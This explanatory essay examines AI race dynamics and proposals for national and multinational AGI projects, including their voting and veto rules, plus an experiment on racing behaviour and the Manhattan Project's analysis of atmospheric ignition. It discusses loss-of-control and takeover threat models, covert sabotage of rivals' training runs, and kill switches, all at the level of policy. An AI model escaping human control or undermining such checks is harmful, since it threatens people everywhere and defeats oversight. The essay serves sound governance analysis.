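Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization would intensify the race with China and would not significantly reduce the risk of AI taking over, compared with having several competing companies under decent regulation. They admit that such regulation may be very hard to achieve. They call their work a rough research note, and they oppose centralization mainly because it would concentrate power. They would reconsider their view on racing if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly.

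### Spending the lead

To spend a lead on safety, a project's leaders need to know roughly how long it is, expect it to last and be willing to use it.

The lead is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI capability cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. A spy might learn how many chips a rival has without learning that its researchers have found a better way to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, treats measuring the American lead as an open research problem.

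A project that misjudges its lead over a rival can quickly lose the time it planned to spend on safety work. In a hypothetical case, a national project reaches AGI in month 0. Its intelligence agencies expect the rival to get there in month 8, so its leaders plan to pause development for six months and keep two in reserve.

| What actually happens | When the rival catches up | Time for safety work before then |
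|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | Month 8 | 6 months, as planned |
| Spies steal the model's weights in month 2, and the rival needs a month to get the model running | Month 3 | 3 months |
| The rival was only three months behind all along | Month 3 | 3 months |
| The rival is eight months behind, but the agencies say two | Month 8 | 2 months at most |

If there has been a theft, or the agencies underestimate the rival, the leaders may not discover the problem until month 5. By then the project has been stopped for two months while the rival pulled ahead, and the leaders must decide whether to finish the safety work. If the agencies overestimate the rival, the project still has its lead, but it skips at least four months of safety work because its leaders don't know they have time for it.

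Even the possibility of theft shortens the pause that a cautious government will risk. Suppose the agencies are sure of the eight-month lead but think there is a 25 percent chance that theft will cut it to three months. The average lead is 6.75 months, but leaders who insist on being 90 percent sure of staying ahead can count on only three months.

### Whether a government would be willing to wait

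A government's willingness to wait depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence. American officials believe there is a 10 percent chance that they will lose control of it in a way that threatens human survival. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop it instead. They consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, because the American state would lose its independence either way, so they take the smaller risk and go ahead.

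The same reasoning can rule out a short delay. Suppose six months of extra safety work would cut the risk of losing control from 10 to 6 percent, but would give China a 5 percent chance of building AGI first. The officials would calculate their total risk as 5 percent plus 6 percent of the remaining 95, or 10.7 percent. That is higher than 10 percent, so they would skip the work. If they considered a Chinese victory only half as bad as extinction, the total would be equivalent to 8.2 percent, and they would do the work.

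Treating the two outcomes as equally bad means an enmity of 1. For any given lead, that value gives the least safety in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, s = Δ/e. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think real officials could reason this way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

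Katzke and Futerman do not think this outcome is inevitable. They distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, from a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example of a trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

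With these payoffs, a government that believes the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 percent.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the usual reason for racing implies that racing is dangerous. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to respond, and such rapid improvement would also leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay by an AI safety researcher at MIT, goes further and calls the competition a "suicide race" that both sides lose if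 either finishes. This is true only if AGI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, as the essay predicts.

A government that shared this view would have a strong reason to wait, while one that doubted it might hurry for fear of conquest. The two main rivals, the United States and China, have so far behaved more like the second. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when a project is this uncertain, yet both countries are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

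### Spies and saboteurs

A lead is also of little use if a rival can destroy the project. Katzke and Futerman argue that better security can make an attack more likely. If Chinese spies can steal the project's research, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they cannot, the Chinese government may conclude that it has to attack the project or accept permanent inferiority.

Katzke and Futerman see three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but a rival could monitor the project's buildings, energy use and supply chains. China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to attack, but then the race would have to be so close that the United States would not have the time for safety that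 was the reason for wanting a lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would begin with espionage. It could then bribe insiders or use hackers to quietly corrupt the training process, so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Burying the data centres would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

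Knowing that rivals might attack its project, each government would hesitate to bid for dominance, and superintelligence would come later. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect that satellites would easily spot a secret compound in the desert, and that it would provoke an attack.

The threat of sabotage could therefore impose a delay that neither government would have chosen. It might also give a national project a reason to show foreign governments that its system is safe, since a rival that fears a runaway AI has a motive to attack. But safety work can remove only part of that motive, because a superintelligence that American leaders controlled perfectly would still threaten China's independence.

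Deterrence of this kind could easily break down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that it would slow both sides but warns that improved security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving each government with only the threat of missile strikes. In their later paper with Rendall, they doubt that a government would start a war with a nuclear-armed country over computing that looked harmless, though it might do so if it saw the rival's AI improving explosively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage one another. A project trying to protect its lead would want to keep rival governments out too.

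Barnett and Scher also rate the dangers of an American national project against those of three alternatives. In their national project scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
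|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher say the national project could impose safeguards centrally and would keep powerful AI away from terrorists. But they give it the same rating for loss of control as the lightly regulated companies, because they expect an arms race. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead, avoid war, build AI that does what its operators intend, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over other countries and prevent its own leaders from seizing power.

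The ratings are the judgment of two researchers who expect superintelligence built in the near future to escape human control by default. They are also coarse, since "high" could mean a 50 percent risk or a 90 percent one. A national project might be considerably safer than the companies and still receive the same rating.

### The case for a large lead

Advocates of a national project can reply that the rivalry with China will exist no matter who builds AGI, and that separate American companies would use up the country's lead by racing one another. On this view, only a large and secure lead could realistically give developers time to work on safety.

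The main alternative is an agreement with China. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a national project, are almost as sceptical of a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

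The reply is most convincing if the lead depends on chips, because a lead that consists mainly of better software is easier to lose. A rival can copy a stolen model in days, but it needs a great deal of computing power to run many copies or train a successor. A country short of chips would also struggle to speed up in response to an American merger. This is one of the conditions under which Hadshar and Davidson think centralization might reduce racing.

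Aschenbrenner also hopes that a strong lead would let the United States negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the American government would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm the country without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Winning the race would still leave the other two risks in their title, starting a war and losing control of AI.

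They also question whether China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story of a race to superintelligence. American policy does not consistently fit that story either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, announcing a national project meant to beat China could start a race.

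China's public behaviour is weak evidence about its intentions, because a government that had decided to race might hide it. This uncertainty is a reason to keep a lead in case China is racing. It is a weaker reason to announce a Manhattan Project, which would alarm the Chinese government whether or not it was already racing.

A national project could also reduce the danger by sharing what it learns about alignment, without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues note that each government has reason to do this, because none benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The decision would sometimes be harder with AI, because some safety training, like InstructGPT's, also makes a system more useful. A project might publish its methods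 for detecting deception but keep secret a method that also improved military planning.

### An experiment with racing players

Little direct evidence shows how people choose between speed and safety in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each person played a company developing a technology and raced against one other player.

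In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

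Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 units if it was 60 percent and 7 units if it was 90 percent. Mutual racing therefore earned slightly more than mutual safety in the 10 percent group and much less in the other two.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, effectively zero. The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. They also expected people who liked gambling to choose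 Unsafe more often, but found no such relationship.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. The size of this effect depends on the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by 1.9 in one statistical model, but by only 1.3 in another that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance.

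The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. A simpler analysis that did not separate these cases also found that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

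The experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave. The players were online volunteers, 28 years old on average, who played the role of companies and competed for a few pounds. They could not negotiate, spy on each other or ask advisers for help. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas losing control of AGI could kill people in both countries. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much more careful a developer would be without one.

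The players reacted more to what their rivals did than to whether their own maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. If political leaders behave similarly, better evidence that AGI is dangerous may not be enough to slow a national project. Its leaders may also need to see that the rival is being careful.

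## What would a multinational project change?

Two governments that suspect each other of neglecting safety could remove the doubt by building AGI together. Advocates often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to share equipment none of them could afford alone. Countries might pool their money for AGI for the same reason, but the comparison doesn't settle whether companies could keep building AGI elsewhere, or which members could stop the project if it became dangerous.

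### One name for several projects

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally train advanced AI. Member states would ban outside training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Cloud companies would have to block larger runs, and members would refuse to export advanced chips to countries that did not join.

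MAGIC's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax" and that progress could be slow. They don't specify who would judge the proof or how members would vote if they disagreed.

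In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, outlines a civilian project that companies and countries would join gradually. He wants them to start by designing chips and data centres that even the most capable spies could not break into. They would then agree on a safety plan, and only after that pool their resources to build AI well beyond human level. One company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent, so that no one has to take a large risk at once. Outsiders might remain free to compete, but the project would aim to get so far ahead that it could take its time.

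The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European institute that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. The think tank's *CERN for AI* puts the budget at €35 billion over three years. A more detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), gives a range of €30 billion to €35 billion, with about €25 billion for data centres.

Finally, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, proposes that "bridge powers" develop frontier models (the most capable of their day) together. Bridge powers are countries that have strong AI researchers but cannot keep up with the United States and China alone.

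| Proposal | Members | Budget | Monopoly | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries, perhaps led by the United States and China | No figure | Yes, through a global ban | Building stops if researchers cannot prove safety |
| Brundage's civilian project | A US-led group at first, eventually all countries | No figure | Not necessarily, but a large lead | An agreed limit on risk; voting rules undecided |
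| Centre for Future Generations' institute | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | No | A board of member states approves major increases in scale |
| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | Tens of billions for infrastructure | No | Left to the founding members |

Some people use "multinational project" to mean a body that would not build leading models. Chatham House, a London think tank, discusses an international institute that would research AI safety and test companies' models, but would depend on those companies for access and information. The institute could increase global spending on safety research, but it could not make a company delay a model.

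### Intelsat for AGI

The research group Forethought gives a much more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" because Intelsat also started with a small group of countries and an interim agreement. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. It defines AGI strictly, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts can.

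The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which is also essential, to make it easier for China to join later.

Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept to the rules, whether or not they joined. Later members, including large companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, though companies would get no vote.

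Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, and both proposals allow their limits to change as algorithms improve. To get approval, a developer would have to accept checks that its model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed outside the project but respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

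The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a longer lead, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Both measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it worked.

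### Who could delay what

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The listed major decisions include choosing the company that builds the system, limiting the values it can be given, deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting a training run.

Suppose the project's safety staff want three more months of testing before a large training run. Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands support the delay, but the United States does not. The United States has 52 percent of the vote, so it can approve the run without the extra testing even if every other country votes for the delay. It could also impose a delay by itself, because the other countries cannot approve the run with their 48 percent.

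When the training run finishes, the United States wants to deploy the model. The same four countries can now block deployment, because only five of the nine founders support it.

| Decision | What it needs | Can the United States approve it alone? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Simple majority | Yes | The United States |
| Adopt a policy on when to test and pause | Two-thirds of votes | No | The United States, or others with more than a third of votes |
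| Deploy a model | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | The United States, any four founders, or others with more than a third of votes |
| Decrypt stored weights | Six founders | No | Any four founders |

The second row gives the smaller members their best chance to influence training. They could refuse to adopt a testing policy unless it required a pause whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. But the United States could also refuse a policy it found too strict, so the result would depend on bargaining.

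The smaller founders could also lose their veto over deployment. Forethought's draft treaty accompanying the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the separate requirement for six founders' support. If the eight smaller founders owned equal shares, the United States and its four supporters in the example would have 59.5 percent. They could win with another 7.2 percent from later members, even if Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands objected.

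The United States might not need any support. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would own 52 of the 77 that counted, or 67.5 percent. The draft treaty has no clause on which shares count, and such a clause may determine whether anyone could block an American decision to deploy.

Members who lost a vote might still be able to stop a training run physically. If any founder could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could halt the project. That would be a strong check, but a member could also threaten a shutdown in an unrelated trade dispute, and a saboteur would need to corrupt only one government. Forethought doesn't specify whether several founders would have to act together. The split encryption keys would do little during training, because the chips need usable weights.

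Another gap is the project's internal use of its models. A system that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer has access to it. If "deployment" means only release to outside users, a simple majority could decide to use such a system internally, and the other founders could not veto this at the stage when Forethought most wants the project to be able to slow down.

### How a monopoly and shared control could buy time

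The main safety argument for these projects is that a monopoly removes the need to hurry. *Taking control* (2023) explains that a worldwide limit on computing power would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without being "locked into a dangerous race". The extra time comes from the limit, so a single government that could impose the same limit on everyone else would have just as much time.

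However, several governments are better placed to impose one. Brundage points out that making the most advanced chips requires a machine that costs about $100 million, and that one Dutch company, ASML, is its only supplier. A project that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could deny rivals much of what they need. It would also turn some possible competitors into members.

The other argument is that governments would check one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence and the project that built it becomes powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. If several governments ran the project and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought would fix each country's share of the vote in advance, because a country could otherwise gain power after AGI by rapidly creating digital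 citizens.

Those checks are meant to prevent a dictatorship. Whether they would also make the project more careful about accidents depends on how much risk each member would accept. Suppose the nine founders' limits on the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe are 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 percent, and the United States' limit is 6 percent. If the United States could decide alone, it would deploy a model with a 5 percent risk. If six founders had to agree, the project could deploy only a model with a risk of 3 percent or less. But if the United States were the most cautious member, with a limit of 0.5 percent, the requirement would not make the project more careful, because the United States could already block deployment.

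A veto also causes delay only if the project has to wait when its members disagree. If a training run had already started and stopping it took a two-thirds vote, the members who wanted to continue would have the veto. A project designed for caution would require broad agreement to proceed and let a minority call a pause. The European institute proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues comes closer to this for training, because a board of member states would have to approve significant increases in scale, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions.

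Members could abuse a right to delay. Brundage worries that a country or company with a secret AI project would vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up. One possible remedy is to leave some decisions to randomly selected people with no stake in a rival project.

Shared control might also lead the project to consider more of the harm it could cause. A national government answers to its own citizens, but an AGI accident could kill people everywhere. Brundage argues that people exposed to the risk deserve a share of the benefits and that the project should be accountable to all of humanity. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would need other countries' consent to deploy a model but not to train one, so it would have to take their losses into account only when deciding on deployment.

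### The pressure to catch up

Without a monopoly, a multinational project would be one more developer in the race, and would probably start behind. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, about a fourteenth as much.

Their blueprint is meant to close that gap. They want the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, warn that time to do so is running out, and recommend streamlined governance that avoids long searches for consensus. This is reasonable advice for a project that needs to catch up, but it also leaves less time for safety work and gives a cautious member fewer chances to object.

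Suppose a new laboratory starts two model generations behind companies that release one every six months. To catch up in 18 months, it must complete five generations while they complete three, which allows 3.6 months for each. If safety testing takes two months per generation, 1.6 months remain for everything else. If the laboratory instead worked at the companies' pace and added two months of testing to each generation, it would fall another six months behind over three generations.

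The laboratory's supporters can reply that it wouldn't need to win. Abecassis and colleagues note that the partnership wouldn't have to earn short-term profits for shareholders. It could concentrate on reliable systems for customers such as governments, and its reputation for responsible work might attract scarce researchers and push companies to improve. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that a European institute would start a "race to the top". In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public entrant that puts safety before speed can start such a race.

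However, the two blueprints justify their cost partly by promising frontier models that would end Europe's dependence on foreign companies. A government that had spent billions on such a model could find it hard to explain why the finished model was still in testing while people used American ones.

Europe has begun to build a laboratory of this kind. On 2 December, the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), seven countries back the non-profit laboratory, which will receive public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and reports that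 the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI's initial funding is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks such a project needs. It is therefore unlikely to lead the race soon, so its founders could put safety first. But Telecompaper describes the laboratory's purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers, and every month of extra testing would delay that.

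### Slow decisions and more places to leak

Large scientific collaborations often take longer and cost more than planned. Chatham House gives the example of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. AI data centres should be faster to expand, because operators can keep adding standard chips and servers. The legal work can also be quick. Petropoulos and colleagues note that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, was operating ten months after it was proposed. It then struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

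An advocate of caution might welcome some slowness. Brundage thinks that some risk aversion is part of the point, but that too much could make the project useless. Delay can make a model safer if researchers use the time to look for deception in it, but not if the time goes to arguing over which country gets a data centre. A slow committee could also be dangerous if the project needed to shut a system down within hours. Forethought lists bureaucratic incompetence among the ways a multinational project could lose control of AI.

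With more members, secrets could also leak from more places. If each of nine governments independently has a 3 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 24 percent. Forethought's split keys would more than offset this risk for stored weights, because a thief would need parts from six governments. The chance of six leaks in the same year would be less than one in ten million.

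Ideas are harder to protect, because a researcher who knows how to train a model twice as efficiently can carry that knowledge to another country. Brundage suggests giving staff access to only some of the project's technical secrets, but admits that restricting access too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Hausenloy and colleagues think the answer might be to let many countries join the ban on outside training while a smaller group works on the most sensitive research.

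### Weak enforcement and the absence of China

A monopoly would depend on the ban that protects it, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how governments would pass and enforce that ban. Limits on computing power are relatively easy to monitor because large training runs need so many chips, but a fixed limit allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years. The project would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring a growing number of ordinary companies under the ban.

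The rules would be especially hard to enforce against the strongest member. In Intelsat for AGI, enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. The other founders would have to rely on the kill switches and the split keys, or threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them. Forethought lists such threats among the ways to persuade the United States to join.

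China has less reason to accept the arrangement. It could join Intelsat for AGI as a later member, but the nine founders would own 67 percent, so no combination of later members could block them when they agreed. China would have to give up training its own frontier models in exchange for a share of the profits and this limited vote. If it refused, the project might have a lead in developing AGI, but it would not have a monopoly.

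Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, though it acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It thinks a project led by the United Nations would be less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multinational project, the figure was 31 percent. On this view, bringing in authoritarian states would increase the risk of a dictatorship, even though it would make a race less likely.

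Brundage would bring China in earlier. Being open about the project's safety and security work might persuade both governments that they shared an interest in avoiding catastrophe. If China stayed out, its growing chip industry might eventually match the project's computing power, but the project could still draw on researchers from many more countries. Brundage concedes that competent outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down.

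### Whether a CERN for AI is a distraction

In 2026 some advocates of strict AI regulation argued that governments should stop discussing a CERN for AI and instead agree on what no developer may do, then create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. They think AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research laboratory would not supply. The politically realistic version of a CERN for AI would try to catch up with the leading companies and do little to restrain them. A version that merged those companies and paused their work would do much more for safety, but the companies and their governments are unlikely to agree to it. Chatham House is similarly concerned that technical research could draw attention away from regulation and accountability.

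A government could support both international oversight and a joint project. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, describes a proposal for an international agency that would monitor computing power and a CERN for AI that would train all frontier models. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. The agency would also supervise the release of the joint project's models.

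A joint project with a monopoly is also hard to separate from a common rule for private companies, because both depend on inspections. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both need inspectors to find forbidden training runs, so governments that wanted either would first have to create much of an inspection system. Once that system worked, inspectors could also enforce a common rule on private companies, and the joint project would no longer be the only way to gain time. The joint project might still help keep the rule in place, because countries that shared in its benefits would have less reason to break the rule.

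The objection is harder to answer for a laboratory like EFAI, which can open even if its competitors face no limits. Its researchers may make useful discoveries about safety, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will be no more obliged to wait than before.

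## What did the Manhattan Project do about the fear of igniting the atmosphere?

Models of races and treaty plans can only suggest how a public AGI project would treat safety. The Manhattan Project was a real national project whose physicists had to consider whether their work could end life on Earth. In 1942 they asked whether an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world, and they correctly concluded that it could not.

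### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met with a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that they were discussing whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could heat deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. This was the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, saw that the same heat might make nuclei fuse in the surrounding air or water.

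Hans Bethe, an expert on the fusion reactions that power stars, worked on the problem and found a reaction between nitrogen nuclei "just incredibly unlikely". He described the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells a different version, in which Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish".

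Oppenheimer, meanwhile, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. They talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Compton recalled in his memoir that they thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that they feared a German bomb and decided to press ahead with the work while trying to measure the risk.

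Accounts differ on how long the doubt lasted. Bethe remembered that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his answer, though Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a theorist at Los Alamos, make a more thorough calculation. *The Berkeley summer study*, a Los Alamos anniversary article, says the worry lasted until the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists relied on theory.

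James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research effort, watched the test and was stunned by how long the flash lasted. He wrote that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people had been joking about a few minutes earlier.

The best-known joke is Enrico Fermi's. Bethe said that Fermi tried to relieve the tension by offering to take bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, and that a few people may have accepted. Time printed a version in which an unnamed scientist offered odds of ten to one. Neither story is evidence that the physicists expected a catastrophe, since nobody could have collected on a bet that the atmosphere would ignite. On the morning of the test, Bethe himself worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

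The surviving detailed calculation is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. LA-602 therefore shows how the physicists reasoned, but not exactly how much they had checked before the test.

### Why the air does not burn

A fire spreads when each burning part gives off enough heat to ignite the next. For a nuclear fire to spread through the air, the hot gas would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. LA-602 compares these two rates.

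Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break apart more easily than those of oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. But electrons in the hot gas also give off X-rays as they pass near nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke explain that air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the gas hot. The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the gas cools and the reaction dies out.

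The three physicists had no measurements, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, and every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV. They also assumed all the energy would go first into heating other nuclei, where it could do the most to keep the reaction going.

Their assumptions imply a rate of energy release at a temperature of about 116 billion degrees, or 10 MeV in the energy units physicists also use for temperature. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. Each presents a target of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and at this temperature they approach one another at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 150,000 reactions a second for each nucleus, or 0.15 in a millionth of a second. Two nuclei share the 17.7 MeV from each reaction, so each nucleus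 gains about 1.3 MeV in that time.

The gas would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin is narrowest just above 10 MeV, where the safety factor falls to about 1.6. If the gas gained 1.3 MeV in a millionth of a second, it would radiate away about 2.1 MeV in the same time.

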